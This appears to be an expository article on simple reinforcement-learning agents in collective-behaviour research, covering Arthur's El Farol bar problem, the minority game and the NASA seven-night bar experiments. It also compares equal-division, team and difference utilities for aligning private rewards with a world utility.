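# Simple learning agents in the study of collective behaviour

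## The research question and the bar problem

Simple learning agents are small computer programs that try out actions, record the reward from each, and gradually favour those with the highest rewards. Researchers in computer science, economics and physics put many of them into a shared environment to study collective behaviour, such as how a crowd spreads itself over places too small to hold it. In one line of this work, which took shape at NASA's Ames Research Center in the late 1990s, researchers keep the same simple learning method throughout, vary the goal that each agent pursues, and measure how well the group as a whole does.

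In *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, Tumer and Agogino (2002) study *collectives*. They define a collective as a set of self-interested agents that try to maximise their own utilities, together with a world utility function that rates the performance of the entire system. A utility here is a rule that assigns a number to whatever happens, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The definition does not require the agents' utilities to agree with the world utility, so every agent can do as well as possible by its own measure while the system as a whole performs badly.

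### How private goals can defeat a common one

The best-known case is a pasture that Hardin (1968) asked readers to imagine in *The Tragedy of the Commons*. It is open to all, and each herdsman keeps as many cattle as he can. Hardin argued that a herdsman who adds an animal keeps the whole gain from it but bears only a fraction of the loss, because everyone shares the harm from overgrazing. According to Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the Oxford political economist William Forster Lloyd gave the same argument in 1832 to explain why the cattle on English commons were puny and the ground bare.

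Suppose that ten herdsmen share the pasture, that an extra cow adds 1 to its owner's utility, and that the grass it eats takes 0.2 from each of the ten, or 2 in total. The owner is 0.8 better off and the group is 1 worse off. If all ten reason this way and add a cow, each gains 1 and loses 2. The NASA papers use Hardin's phrase, "tragedy of the commons", for any system in which agents lower the utility of the whole by pursuing their own.

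### Utilities, learning and equilibrium

The *world utility*, written G, scores the behaviour of the whole collective. Tumer and Wolpert, in *A Survey of Collectives*, give the example of a data network, where G could be the total throughput. If a system has no stated purpose, an analyst can construct a G, such as the sum of the agents' utilities or the utility of the worst-off agent. These two choices reward quite different behaviour. For a national economy, Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, suggest the average of gross domestic product over time. They add that an observer defines such a measure from outside, and the people in the economy need not know or care about it.

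The *private utility*, written g, is the function that a single agent tries to maximise. (*Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* calls it the payoff utility.) A network router's g might be the speed at which its own packets arrive. Conventional routers work in much this way, each sending packets by the route with the shortest expected time. *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems* points out that this method doesn't account for the bottlenecks it may cause elsewhere.

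Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with agents of this kind. The agent acts, receives a number (the reward) that partly reflects its private utility, and adjusts how it chooses so as to get higher rewards. No teacher supplies the correct action, so the agent has to find it by trial and error, balancing actions that have earned high rewards so far against others that might earn more. A single learner could in principle control the entire system and so avoid conflicts between agents, but it would face too many joint choices. With 168 agents and seven options each, there are 7^168 combinations, or roughly 10^142. Giving each agent its own learner cuts the options per learner back to seven, but it also brings back the conflict between agents in the pasture problem.

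A *Nash equilibrium* is a natural resting point for a group of learners. It is a set of choices in which each agent has made its best choice given what all the others have chosen. Driving on the left is an equilibrium in a country where everyone else drives on the left. The idea goes back to *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (Nash, 1950), which showed that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may choose at random with fixed probabilities. An equilibrium can be a bad outcome. The ten herdsmen with an extra cow each are in equilibrium, because a herdsman who took his own cow away would give up 1 to save 0.2.

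### Arthur's bar

The NASA group took its test case from economics. Arthur (1994) argued in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* that economists assume far more logical deduction than people can manage. He illustrated this with a puzzle about El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe with Irish music on Thursday nights. Each week, one hundred people decide whether to go, and the evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 turn up. They cannot confer, and they know only how many came in past weeks.

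No forecast that everyone shares can come true. If all hundred expect a quiet night, all of them go and the bar is packed; if all expect a crowd, the bar is empty. Equilibria do exist. Whenever exactly 59 people go, none of the 59 would rather have stayed at home, and none of the other 41 could join them without bringing the count to 60. But there is an enormous number of ways to pick the 59, and nothing in the rules favours any of them. (Wolpert and Tumer describe the difficulty as essentially a lack of equilibria without randomness, which is right only if all hundred people have to follow the same rule.)

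Arthur simulated the bar with 100 agents. He gave each agent a set of forecasting rules (6, 12 or 23, say), such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and each agent acted on whichever of its rules had been most accurate so far. Individual agents kept switching rules, yet mean attendance always converged to 60. Arthur explained that the system corrects itself. If 70 per cent of the forecasts in use stayed above 60 for a long time, only about 30 people would come, and agents would then switch to the lower forecasts because those had been more accurate. This requires some variety in the rules, because if every rule could only predict attendance below 60, everyone would go every week.

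He also anticipated the objection that his agents were too crude. He granted that more intelligent forecasters might behave differently, but said he would be surprised if they changed the results qualitatively. He did not test this expectation.

According to Santa Fe Institute's *The El Farol Bar Problem*, few people noticed the paper until physicists took it up. In 1997 two of them, Challet and Zhang, simplified the bar problem into what they called the minority game. In their paper, *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, an odd number of players choose between sides A and B, and each player on the less popular side wins a point. The players remember only which side won in the last few rounds. The population as a whole scores the most points when the split is nearly even. With 1,001 players, a split of 500 to 501 yields 500 points, while a split of 1 to 1,000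 yields one point. Wolpert and Tumer treat the minority game as the bar problem with the capacity set at half the population. Challet's *Shedding light on El Farol* later showed that the two are equivalent if the customers' strategies meet a certain condition.

The minority game also bears on Arthur's hunch. Challet and Zhang compared populations of players who remembered 6, 8 and 10 rounds. Attendance on side A averaged around one half in all of them, but it varied less when memories were longer, so the group wasted fewer points. Whether that counts as a qualitative change depends on whether one cares about average attendance or how well the group did.

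### Seven nights

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, changed the puzzle so that it had an explicit world utility. Their agents do not decide whether to go out. Each of them picks one of seven nights of the coming week, and the whole thing then repeats. A night that y agents attend is worth

y · exp(−y/c)

where c is a fixed number that sets the comfortable size of the crowd. The factor y grows as people arrive and the exponential shrinks, so both an empty bar and a crowded one are worth little. The slope of the curve is exp(−y/c) · (1 − y/c), which is positive below c, zero at c and negative above it. A night is therefore worth most when exactly c agents attend. The score for a week is the sum over its seven nights, and G adds up the weeks.

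The experiments used c = 6. The table shows what a night is worth at several attendance levels, and what each attendee would get if they all split that value equally.

| Agents attending (y) | Worth of the night | Equal share per attendee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 1.82 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 2.21 | 0.37 |
| 12 | 1.62 | 0.14 |
| 24 | 0.44 | 0.02 |

Seven comfortable nights, with six agents each, would take 42 agents. Wolpert and colleagues used four times as many, 168, so at least one night must be crowded. If the agents spread themselves evenly, 24 come each night, and the week is worth 7 × 0.44, or about 3.1. The week is worth the most, about 13.2, when six agents come on each of six nights and the remaining 132 all come on the seventh. Each of the six nights is then worth 2.21, and the crowded night is worth practically nothing.

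Suppose the agents start from that best week, and each agent's private utility is an equal share of its own night's value, which seems a natural choice. An agent on the packed night gets almost nothing, but would get 0.31 by moving to a night with six attendees. Its arrival would reduce the combined share of those six by 0.34, so the week as a whole would lose about 0.03. That loss is small, but every other agent on the packed night has the same reason to move. Once there are 24 agents on every night, no agent has a reason to switch, because it would join a crowd of 25 and get a slightly smaller share. This even spread is a Nash equilibrium, and it is worth less than a quarter of the best week.

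Wolpert and colleagues call this a tragedy of the commons. It differs from Hardin's pasture in that the 132 agents on the packed night each gain a little from the even spread. If G were the utility of the worst-off agent in a given week, the even spread would be the better outcome. The lopsided week would leave everyone better off only if the agents took turns on the good nights. The average share would then be about 0.08 a week instead of 0.02. A designer may not mind which satellites or routers end up on the packed night, but with people it would matter a good deal.

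The researchers also ran a version in which only one night counts and its worth is multiplied by seven. The ideal there is six agents on that night and 162 on the others. The minority game fits the same scheme. It has two "nights", one of which stands for staying at home. The less popular one is worth as many points as it has attendees, and the other is worth nothing. Dividing the points equally gives each winner one.

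Kets, in *The Costs of Miscoordination*, presents the bar problem as an example of a much more general class of problems. Arthur mentioned lunchrooms at noon as another case, and Wolpert and colleagues had in mind trading programs that must each choose a market in which to sell.

### Which goals should the agents have?

Scientists who study natural collectives such as ecosystems usually start from the local rules and work out what the whole will do. Wolpert and Tumer posed the inverse problem. They asked which private utilities to give a large number of learning agents so that a world utility, G, is high when each agent pursues its own. Physicists asked the same question about the minority game. *Competition between adaptive agents* contains a "reverse problem" that starts from a world utility and looks for the private payoff to match.

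The closest field in economics is mechanism design, the search for market rules and incentives that lead people to act as a designer would like. But people already have their own preferences, so an anti-trust law, for example, can only add penalties to what a company already wants. Someone who builds artificial agents can write g from scratch, which makes the space of possible answers much larger.

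Wolpert and Tumer asked their question "assuming the RL algorithms are able to achieve high rewards". Under that assumption, it seems to matter little which algorithm the agents run. For the bar problem, Wolpert and colleagues therefore chose a learner they called "arguably 'dumber'" than Arthur's forecasters. It keeps a running estimate of the reward for each night and mostly picks the better nights. With the learner held fixed, the choice of private utility alone determined whether the group reached the best outcome or stayed far below it.

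That choice of learner raises three questions that are central to the rest of the subject. Why study collective behaviour with agents this simple, when people and most of the programs that now act for them are far more capable? Do the findings hold for more sophisticated agents, including stronger reinforcement learners and agents whose actions a large language model chooses in response to a text prompt? Do they hold in populations of thousands or millions, where each agent has almost no effect on the whole?

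A single yes or no for all the findings would be of little use, because they make separate claims about which private utility leads to a good joint outcome once the agents succeed in maximising it, how fast they learn under it, and which outcome they reach when several are possible. A change of learner could affect one of these without affecting another. Similarly, longer memories in the minority game left average attendance at one half but reduced the fluctuations around it.

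## What counts as a simple learning agent

Whether findings about simple agents apply to other agents depends on what is simple about them. The agent that Wolpert and colleagues built for the seven-night bar problem consists of seven reward estimates, a rule for updating them and a rule for choosing a night.

### The learning rule

At the end of each week, the agent changes the estimate for the night it attended and leaves the other six alone. It moves that estimate part of the way towards the reward it has just received:

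Q_i ← Q_i + α (r − Q_i)

Here Q_i is the estimate for night i, r is the reward, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. Over repeated weeks, the rule makes each estimate a weighted average of past rewards, with older rewards counting for less. The latest reward has a weight of α, the one before it α(1 − α), the one before that α(1 − α)², and so on.

In their 2001 experiments, Wolpert and Tumer computed such an average directly, with weights that fall exponentially with the age of a reward, because old rewards become poor evidence of what a night is worth now as the other agents learn. The two versions differ slightly, because a reward loses weight with each later visit on the same night of the week under the 1999 rule, but with each week that passes under the 2001 rule. Suppose that α is 0.1 in the 1999 rule and that the weights shrink by a tenth each week in the 2001 rule.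 If an agent has long gone out every Tuesday, its newest Tuesday reward has a weight of 0.1 under both rules. If the agent returns to Tuesday after twenty weeks, the new reward still has a weight of 0.1 under the 1999 rule, but about 0.45 under the 2001 rule.

The agent then picks its next night at random, with probabilities that favour the higher estimates:

P(i) = exp(Q_i / T) / Σ_j exp(Q_j / T)

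This is *Boltzmann choice*, also known as softmax. The number T, called the temperature after the term in physics, sets how random the choice is. For example, an agent might choose between two nights with estimates of 1.0 and 0.8. At a temperature of 0.1, it is e² (about 7.4) times as likely to choose the night with the higher estimate, so the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12. At a temperature of 1, it is only about 1.22 times as likely to choose that night, and the probabilities are about 0.55 and 0.45.

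Suppose that the agent at temperature 0.1 picks the better night, finds it crowded and receives 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.2, its estimate falls from 1.0 to 0.9, and the probability that it picks the same night next week falls from 0.88 to 0.73. An agent that always picked the night with the highest estimate could abandon a good night after a few crowded evenings and never learn that the crowd had left. Boltzmann choice avoids this because it gives every night some chance of being picked. Its probabilities also maximise the sum of the expected reward (by the agent's own estimates) and T times the entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread.

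Since the formula divides the estimates by T, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the temperature. This complicates any experiment that changes the private utility and holds the learner fixed, because a difference in scale between two utilities also changes how randomly the agents behave. In 1999 Wolpert and colleagues used the same learning parameters for every utility, with a temperature that fell over time. In 2001 Wolpert and Tumer kept the temperature constant within a run, and in one set of experiments they gave each utility the temperatures at which it did best. That comparison is fairer, though the learners were no longer strictly identical.

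An agent that runs the algorithm has no record of how many other agents there are or what they did, and it doesn't have the formula that links attendance to reward. A growing crowd affects the agent only by reducing its rewards.

### Ways of being simple

An agent can be simple in some respects and elaborate in others. It may store little about the past, observe little of the current situation (the *state*), or have no model of what the other agents will do. It may keep its estimates in a plain table instead of using *function approximation*, in which a formula with adjustable parameters, such as a neural network, estimates values even for situations the agent has never met. It may also start with no knowledge of the world, or need very little computation for each decision. The bar learner is simple in all six respects, which is unusual among agents that researchers have put into such games.

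| Agent | What it stores | What it sees before choosing | What it has on the other agents | What it starts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar learner | One reward estimate per action | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, or rewards from a random trial period |
| Arthur's forecaster | Some forecasting rules and their recent accuracy | Past attendance | A forecast of total attendance | The rules and the threshold of 60 |
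| Minority-game player | A few strategy tables and their scores | The last few winning sides | Nothing explicit | The tables |
| Random bidder | Nothing | At most its own price limit | Nothing | Nothing |
| Q-learner with states | One estimate per action in each state | The current state | Nothing, unless the state includes it | Nothing |
| Joint-action learner | One estimate per combination of all agents' actions | What the others did earlier | How often each one takes each action | Nothing |
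| Deep reinforcement learner | The weights of a neural network | Often a detailed observation | Whatever the network picks up | Usually random weights |
| Language-model agent | Fixed weights and the text of its prompt | The prompt | Whatever the text and training provide | Knowledge from a large body of text |

Arthur's forecasters have more information than the bar learner, but Wolpert and Tumer were not impressed by them as learners. They described most algorithms in the bar literature as "so patently deficient that they have never even been considered" by reinforcement-learning researchers, and thought that using these algorithms would make the experiments hard to interpret. They therefore wanted a learner near the bottom of the range that their own field took seriously, and expected even a slightly more sophisticated one to perform better.

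In the minority game, a strategy is a table that gives an action for every possible recent history. A player who remembers eight rounds needs 2⁸, or 256, entries in each table. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) explains that this limited reasoning is deliberate, because the agents cannot compute optimal strategies and must rely on a small set of rules. A player learns which of its tables to use but never changes their entries. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes these fixed strategies as a major limitation. Economists have also simulated markets with even simpler traders, who bid at random and don't learn.

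*Q-learning* is a standard algorithm of reinforcement learning, and the bar learner is its smallest case. A full Q-learner keeps a separate estimate for each action in each state, and it also looks ahead:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′))

The agent took action a in state s and arrived in state s′. The last term is the highest estimate for any action available in s′, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight future rewards get. With a single state and γ = 0, this is the bar learner's rule.

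Even one extra piece of information makes the table much larger. The same review describes Q-learners in a version of Arthur's bar where the state is last round's attendance. With one hundred customers, there would be 101 states and two actions, so each agent would need 202 estimates instead of two. In that study, most agents settled into a fixed preference for going or staying at home, while one "pathetic individual" kept switching, to the benefit of everyone but itself. Agents can sort themselves this way without the extra information. According to *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), Whitehead had already shown that reinforcement learning in the bar problem leads to one group of regulars and another that never comes. In Arthur's model, the agents who attended kept changing while average attendance stayed at 60. So the learning rule can affect who attends, even when total attendance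 is about the same.

Claus and Boutilier (1998) introduced the distinction between independent and joint-action learners. An *independent learner* estimates the value of its own actions and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Wolpert and colleagues note that their bar agent resembles this type. A *joint-action learner* observes what the other agents do, estimates the reward for each combination of actions, and counts how often the others choose each of their actions.

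*Analyzing Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Using Evolutionary Dynamics* ('t Hoen and Tuyls, 2004) studies, for another purpose, a small game that shows how joint-action learners differ from independent learners. Two agents each choose one of two tasks. If they choose different tasks, both earn 1. If they choose the same task, chance decides which of them gets the 1, so each earns 0.5 on average. Suppose one agent chooses task A 70 per cent of the time. If the other is a joint-action learner that has been given the four average payoffs, it calculates that task A is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65 to it, and that task B is worth 0.85. An independent learner arrives at about the same two numbers by averaging its own rewards, with no information that another agent exists. If the first agent then changes how often it chooses each task, the joint-action learner only has to revise its count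 of that agent's choices, whereas the independent learner has to try both tasks again to update its estimates.

This advantage requires many more estimates in larger groups. In the seven-night bar with 168 agents, a joint-action learner would need one for each of the roughly 10^142 combinations of actions. It would need far fewer if it tracked only the attendance on each night, but the designer would then have told it which feature of the crowd matters.

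Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, so that experience in one situation also changes the estimates for similar ones. Such an agent usually still starts without prior knowledge and learns from numerical rewards. Language-model agents are a larger departure. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues point out in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (2026) that these agents enter an interaction with extensive knowledge, including expectations about social behaviour, and that their weights then stay fixed. They adapt only through the text in their prompt, and the adaptation can disappear once that text is gone. Their goals usually come in words too. To change such an agent's private utility, an experimenter may have to rewrite an instruction, and the agent's response to the new wording depends on its training as well as on the utility.

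### From the learning rule to an equation

With an agent as simple as the bar learner, theorists can often replace a long series of random choices with a differential equation for the choice probabilities. *A selection-mutation model for q-learning in multi-agent systems* (Tuyls, Verbeeck and Lenaerts, 2003) does this for Q-learning. *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* (Sato and Crutchfield, 2002) derives an equation of the same form from a slightly different rule.

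Both results use the *replicator dynamics* of evolutionary biology, in which a type's share of the population grows if its payoff is above the population's average and shrinks if it is below. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in the Infinite Memory Limit* (2020) explains how this carries over to learning. Each population corresponds to one agent, and the share of each type corresponds to the probability of each action, so an action becomes more likely if its payoff is above the agent's average. Börgers and Sarin found this connection in the 1990s for an even simpler learning rule.

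The derivation is short. Let x_i be the probability that an agent takes action i, and r_i the average reward for that action, given how the others are currently choosing. Boltzmann choice ties the odds between two actions to their estimates:

ln(x_i / x_j) = (Q_i − Q_j) / T

If the learning steps are small, the luck in individual rewards averages out, and each estimate moves smoothly towards r_i at the rate α. The left-hand side of the equation then changes at the rate

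(α/T)(r_i − r_j) − α ln(x_i / x_j)

The reward difference pushes the odds towards the better action, while the second part pulls them back towards even. Written for a single probability, this becomes

dx_i/dt = (α/T) x_i (r_i − Σ_j x_j r_j) + α x_i Σ_j x_j ln(x_j / x_i)

The first term is the replicator dynamics. The sum inside it is the agent's average reward, so the term is positive for actions that do better than average. The second term, which comes from exploration, raises the probability of rare actions and lowers that of common ones, much as mutation keeps rare types in a biological population. With two actions worth 1.0 and 0.8 and a temperature of 0.1, an agent that starts at even odds moves towards the better action until the two terms cancel at probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, as in the earlier example. Each agent has its own equation, and the equations are linked because each agent's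 r_i depends on the probabilities of all the others.

In Sato and Crutchfield's version, agents instead add each reward to a running total and lose a fraction α of it at each step. With α = 0 they forget nothing, the exploration term vanishes, and the pure replicator dynamics remains, whereas a bar learner with α = 0 would never learn anything.

't Hoen and Tuyls used the equation to predict when the two agents in their task game would divide the work. (Their τ is 1/T in the notation here, so a high τ means little randomness.) At a temperature of 0.1, the point where both agents choose at random is an unstable resting point. If one agent starts to favour one task, its partner gains by favouring the other, and they increasingly choose different tasks. When 't Hoen and Tuyls ran actual Q-learners from 25 starting points, the learners divided the work as predicted. They concluded that at a temperature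 of 0.5, neither agent would settle fully on a task of its own.

Putting the game's average payoffs into the equation shows that the change occurs at a temperature of 0.25. Above that, exploration keeps both agents choosing at random, and they collide half the time. Below it, they settle on different tasks. At 0.1, each agent takes its usual task about 99.3 per cent of the time, and they collide in roughly one round in seventy. The payoffs are the same at every temperature, so an experimenter who tried only temperatures above 0.25 could wrongly blame the payoffs for the failure to coordinate.

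The private utility enters the equation only through the rewards r_i. The learner's characteristics enter through α, which sets the speed of learning, and T, which sets how strongly reward differences count against exploration. This separation makes the bar learner convenient for studying utilities. Researchers usually can't write an equation this short that separates the utility from the learner for a deep network or a language model.

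### What the equation assumes

The equation describes the average course of learning and holds only under certain conditions. Sato and Crutchfield assume that the agents choose independently of one another and interact many times before their probabilities change noticeably, so each agent faces a nearly constant environment between updates. *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning* (2011) gives the equation for any number of players and also requires rewards to have only a small effect on each update. It plots a learner that updates after every five rounds, whose path fluctuates around the smooth curve. The form given above also requires that rewards depend only on the current actions and that the temperature stay constant. The constant temperature fits the bar experiments of 2001 better than those of 1999.

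The derivation also assumes that all of an agent's estimates move at the same rate, but the bar learner updates only its estimate for the night it attended, so its estimates for unpopular nights change more slowly. Frequency-adjusted Q-learning corrects for this by dividing each step by the probability of the action taken. The resting points are the same without the correction, because an estimate still stops moving only when it equals the average reward. But the agents take a different path, and where there are several resting points they may end up at a different one. In *Mutation-bias learning*, Bauer, West and colleagues instead designed a deliberately simple learner and proved that its behaviour approximates replicator dynamics with mutation. Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015) survey the wider effort to analyse learning algorithms in this way.

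Agents that follow a simple rule can behave in complicated ways. Sato and Crutchfield had two of their agents play rock-paper-scissors and varied the rewards for a tie. In some cases the agents settled at the Nash equilibrium, where each action has a probability of one third. In others their probabilities cycled or moved chaotically, with tiny differences at the start growing into entirely different paths. Chaos is also a concern in games with many players. If the agents forget nothing, their probabilities can still average out to the equilibrium over time without settling there, so average behaviour can look orderly even when no agent has found a stable way to play.

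### A language model with one adjustable number

Some agents learn in a simple way but contain a complex model. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studied groups of seven agents that compete for a shared resource, such as charging points for cars. Each agent contains a small language model with between 124 and 410 million fixed parameters. In the versions with learning, only a single number, p, between 0 and 1, adapts.

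In each round, the language model receives a string of digits such as "3,1,2,4,", which records how many agents tried to use the resource in recent rounds. It assigns a probability to each digit that could come next. A separate program, which has the resource's capacity, adds up the probabilities of all digits that do not exceed it. The result, q, is the model's probability that the next round will not be overloaded. The agent then tries to use the resource with probability

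p q + (1 − p)(1 − q)

An agent follows the forecast when p = 1 and does the reverse when p = 0. If q is 0.9, an agent with p = 0.83 tries to use the resource with a probability of about 0.76, and one with p = 0.17 does so with a probability of about 0.24. At p = 0.5 the formula always gives 0.5, whatever the forecast. One of the seven agents started at this value, and while it stayed there, its language model had no effect on its probability of trying to use the resource. Agents score +1 for using the resource when there is room or holding back when there is not, and −1 otherwise. They learn through small random changes to p.

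This agent is not a simple learning agent under the algorithm set out above, because it has no reward estimate for each action and its random choice depends on a forecast of demand. It adjusts fewer quantities with experience than the bar learner, which adjusts seven. But it takes recent history as input, starts with whatever its model learned from text, and needs hundreds of millions of parameters for a decision that the bar learner makes with seven.

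Johnson stresses that the agents are real language models, where earlier work on such games used "algorithmic abstractions", but this is true only of the forecasts. The model receives no instructions, no goal and no news of its score, and the separate program turns its output into an action. Johnson's agents are more like Arthur's customers than like an agent that reads a description of the game and decides what to do. They have a fixed way of forecasting demand and an adjustable tendency to follow the forecast or go against it. The behaviour of these groups is therefore better evidence about forecasters of that kind than about language models that reason over a prompt.

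## How the utility function shapes coordination

The bar learner responds only to its own rewards, so changing the function that produces them can change how the whole group behaves. Two properties of that function matter most, and a utility can have either without the other. A private utility is *aligned* with the world utility if an agent that increases its private utility also increases the world utility. It is *learnable* if the agent can tell from its reward whether its own action was good.

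### Alignment

Let z stand for the actions of all the agents together, and let z′ be the same list with only agent i's action changed. The private utility g_i is aligned with the world utility G if, for every such pair,

g_i(z) ≥ g_i(z′) exactly when G(z) ≥ G(z′)

The NASA papers call a system "factored" if, whenever one agent changes its action and the others keep theirs, that agent's private utility and the world utility both rise, both fall or both stay the same. The change can still lower other agents' private utilities.

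Wolpert and colleagues point out that a system whose private utilities add up to the world utility can still move quickly to the lowest world utility. Equal division in the seven-night bar is such a system, because the agents on each night split its value and the shares add up to the value of the week. Any change that makes every agent better off must therefore raise the total, but agents don't wait for such changes. In the best week of the bar, an agent gains by leaving the packed night for a night of six even though G falls, so equal division is not aligned.

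*Team utility* is the simplest aligned choice. Every agent receives the world utility itself, so g_i and G cannot move in different directions.

### What an equilibrium guarantees

Suppose that agents with aligned utilities have reached a Nash equilibrium. No agent can then raise its private utility by changing only its own action, so by the definition of alignment, no agent can raise G that way either. Wolpert and colleagues call such a point a critical point of world utility, a calculus term for a place where a function is level, such as a peak, the bottom of a valley or a saddle. Conversely, where G is as high as it can be, no agent can raise it alone, so no agent can raise its private utility alone. The best outcome is therefore always an equilibrium when utilities are aligned, whereas under equal division the best week in the bar is not an equilibrium.

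An aligned system can have other equilibria that are much worse. Suppose that two agents with team utility each choose a radio channel, and that G is 2 if they both choose channel A, 1 if they both choose channel B, and 0 if they choose different channels. Once both are on channel B, switching alone would reduce G from 1 to 0, so they stay there even though G would be 2 if they both moved to channel A.

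The bar has another kind of poor equilibrium, in which each of the 168 agents picks its night at random, with a probability of one seventh for each night. All nights then have the same expected attendance, so no agent can change the expected value of the week by favouring one of them. That value is about 3.5, compared with 13.2 for the best week. With aligned utilities, though, this equilibrium is unstable. If one night becomes slightly busier than the rest, an extra agent does less harm there than elsewhere, so other agents gain by joining it and attendance becomes more uneven.

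Wolpert and colleagues conclude that a factored system cannot suffer a tragedy of the commons. This is correct in the sense that no agent can gain at the expense of the whole, but a group in a factored system can still settle on channel B.

### Learnability

A practical weakness of team utility is that every agent's reward depends on everyone's actions. In the best week, 36 agents are on the good nights, and G falls by 0.034 if any one of them moves to the packed night. An agent that receives only G cannot tell from it whether the drop came from its own move or another agent's.

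The *learnability* of a private utility compares the two influences:

learnability of g_i = (how strongly g_i responds to agent i's action) / (how strongly g_i responds to all the other agents' actions)

The formal definition of the ratio divides the length of one gradient by the length of another. To take gradients, Wolpert and colleagues write an action as a list of seven numbers, with a 1 for the night attended and a 0 for each of the others. They liken the result to a signal-to-noise ratio. A high value means that a change in an agent's reward usually depends at least partly on what the agent did.

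Tumer and Agogino combine alignment and learnability in one equation. They give each agent a score between 0 and 1 for its current action, equal to the fraction of its possible actions that would have been no better for it while the others kept theirs. A score of 1 means that the agent could not have done better. Let ε_g be the list of these scores by the agents' private utilities, ε_G the list by the world utility, and s the designer's choice of private utilities. The probability of reaching a given value of G is then

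P(G | s) = ∫ P(G | ε_G, s) [ ∫ P(ε_G | ε_g, s) P(ε_g | s) dε_g ] dε_G

The last factor, P(ε_g | s), describes how well the agents do by their own utilities, and a more learnable utility improves it. The middle factor describes whether doing well by a private utility also means doing well by G. Alignment guarantees this, because it makes the two lists of scores identical. The first factor describes how high G is when no agent, or hardly any, could raise it alone. The two agents on channel B have perfect scores but a poor result, so their problem is entirely in this factor. Neither alignment nor learnability improves it, and Tumer and Agogino leave it to search methods such as simulated annealing, which use randomness to escape poor local optima.

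### The difference utility

The NASA group wanted a utility that was as well aligned as team utility and easier to learn. Their answer was to subtract from G whatever the agent had no part in:

D_i(z) = G(z) − G(z with agent i's action replaced by a fixed one)

The second term is the same whatever agent i does, because the formula replaces its action with the fixed one. So if the agent changes its action, D_i and G change by the same amount, which means D_i is aligned. The proof works for any fixed replacement and, more generally, for any subtracted term that doesn't depend on the agent's action. All utilities of this form are called *difference utilities*.

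If the replacement action is "do nothing", D_i measures how much the agent's presence adds to G. Wolpert and Tumer named it the "wonderful life utility" after Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. In the film, other people's lives also turn out differently, but to compute D_i, one keeps the other agents' actions the same and evaluates G a second time.

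In the bar, the replacement is staying at home. Six of the seven nights are the same in both terms and cancel. If x agents attend agent i's night, what remains is

D_i = φ(x) − φ(x − 1), where φ(y) = y · exp(−y/6)

The table gives the rewards of an agent considering a move, first from the packed night of the best week and then from an even spread of 24 agents a night.

| Private utility | Best week: stay with the 132 | Best week: join a night of six | Even spread: stay | Even spread: join another night |
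|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 0.000 | 0.311 | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| Team utility | 13.244 | 13.216 | 3.077 | 3.083 |
| Difference utility | 0.000 | −0.027 | −0.058 | −0.052 |

Under equal division, the bad arrangement, an even spread of agents across nights, is stable, while the good one, with one packed night, is not. The difference utility reverses this, because an agent loses 0.027 by leaving the packed night and gains 0.006 by leaving the even spread. Team utility changes by the same amounts, but these are small relative to its total.

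In this bar, the difference utility leads to the best week from any starting point if agents move one at a time and only when they gain. If two nights each have more than a dozen agents, moving an agent from the smaller crowd to the larger one raises the week's value. An equilibrium without random choices can therefore have only one large crowd, with six agents on each of the other six nights. The crowd's members and night can vary, but the value of the week is always 13.24. A different formula for the value of each night could easily have produced several equilibria of unequal value, so the bar is a mild test of the first factor in Tumer and Agogino's equation.

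The difference utility also removes much of the noise. If everyone again picks nights at random, the bar's formula gives the team reward a standard deviation of about 0.24 from week to week, compared with about 0.03 for the difference reward of an agent that keeps to one night. Wolpert and colleagues put the ratio of the two learnabilities at roughly 11. Some noise remains because other agents still join and leave the agent's night. If one of the six agents on a good night leaves, the difference reward of each remaining agent rises from 0.03 to 0.12.

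### The 1999 experiment

Wolpert and colleagues ran the bar problem with 168 agents under equal division, team utility and the difference utility, using the same learner for all three and averaging over 50 runs. Groups with the difference utility converged to the best world reward, and groups with team utility eventually did too. Groups under equal division did very badly, and their results got worse as the agents learned.

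When all seven nights counted equally, agents using the team utility took 6,500 weeks to converge, more than 30 times as long as those using the difference utility. A typical example of attendance at week 2,000 shows each group's progress toward convergence.

| Private utility | World reward in the example | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
| Difference utility | 13.05 | Six agents on each of six nights, 132 on the seventh |
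| Team utility | 6.01 | Between the other two in value |
| Equal division | 3.25 | Evenly spread over the week |

The best possible week is worth 13.24 and a perfectly even one 3.08, so the first and last groups were close to the arrangements that the payoffs predict. The figure of 6.01 comes from a group that was still learning. Team utility leads to the same outcome as the difference utility but much later, so someone who stopped the experiment at week 2,000 might have wrongly concluded that it leads to a poor outcome.

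In the version where only one night counts, team utility took 1,250 weeks. That was about five times as long as the difference utility took according to one account, and more than four times as long according to an earlier conference paper by Wolpert and colleagues. Equal division fails more severely in this version. The other six nights are worth nothing, so every agent has a reason to choose the one valuable night, even for a tiny share of it. If all 168 agents go that night, the week is worth less than a billionth, compared with 15.5 if only six go.

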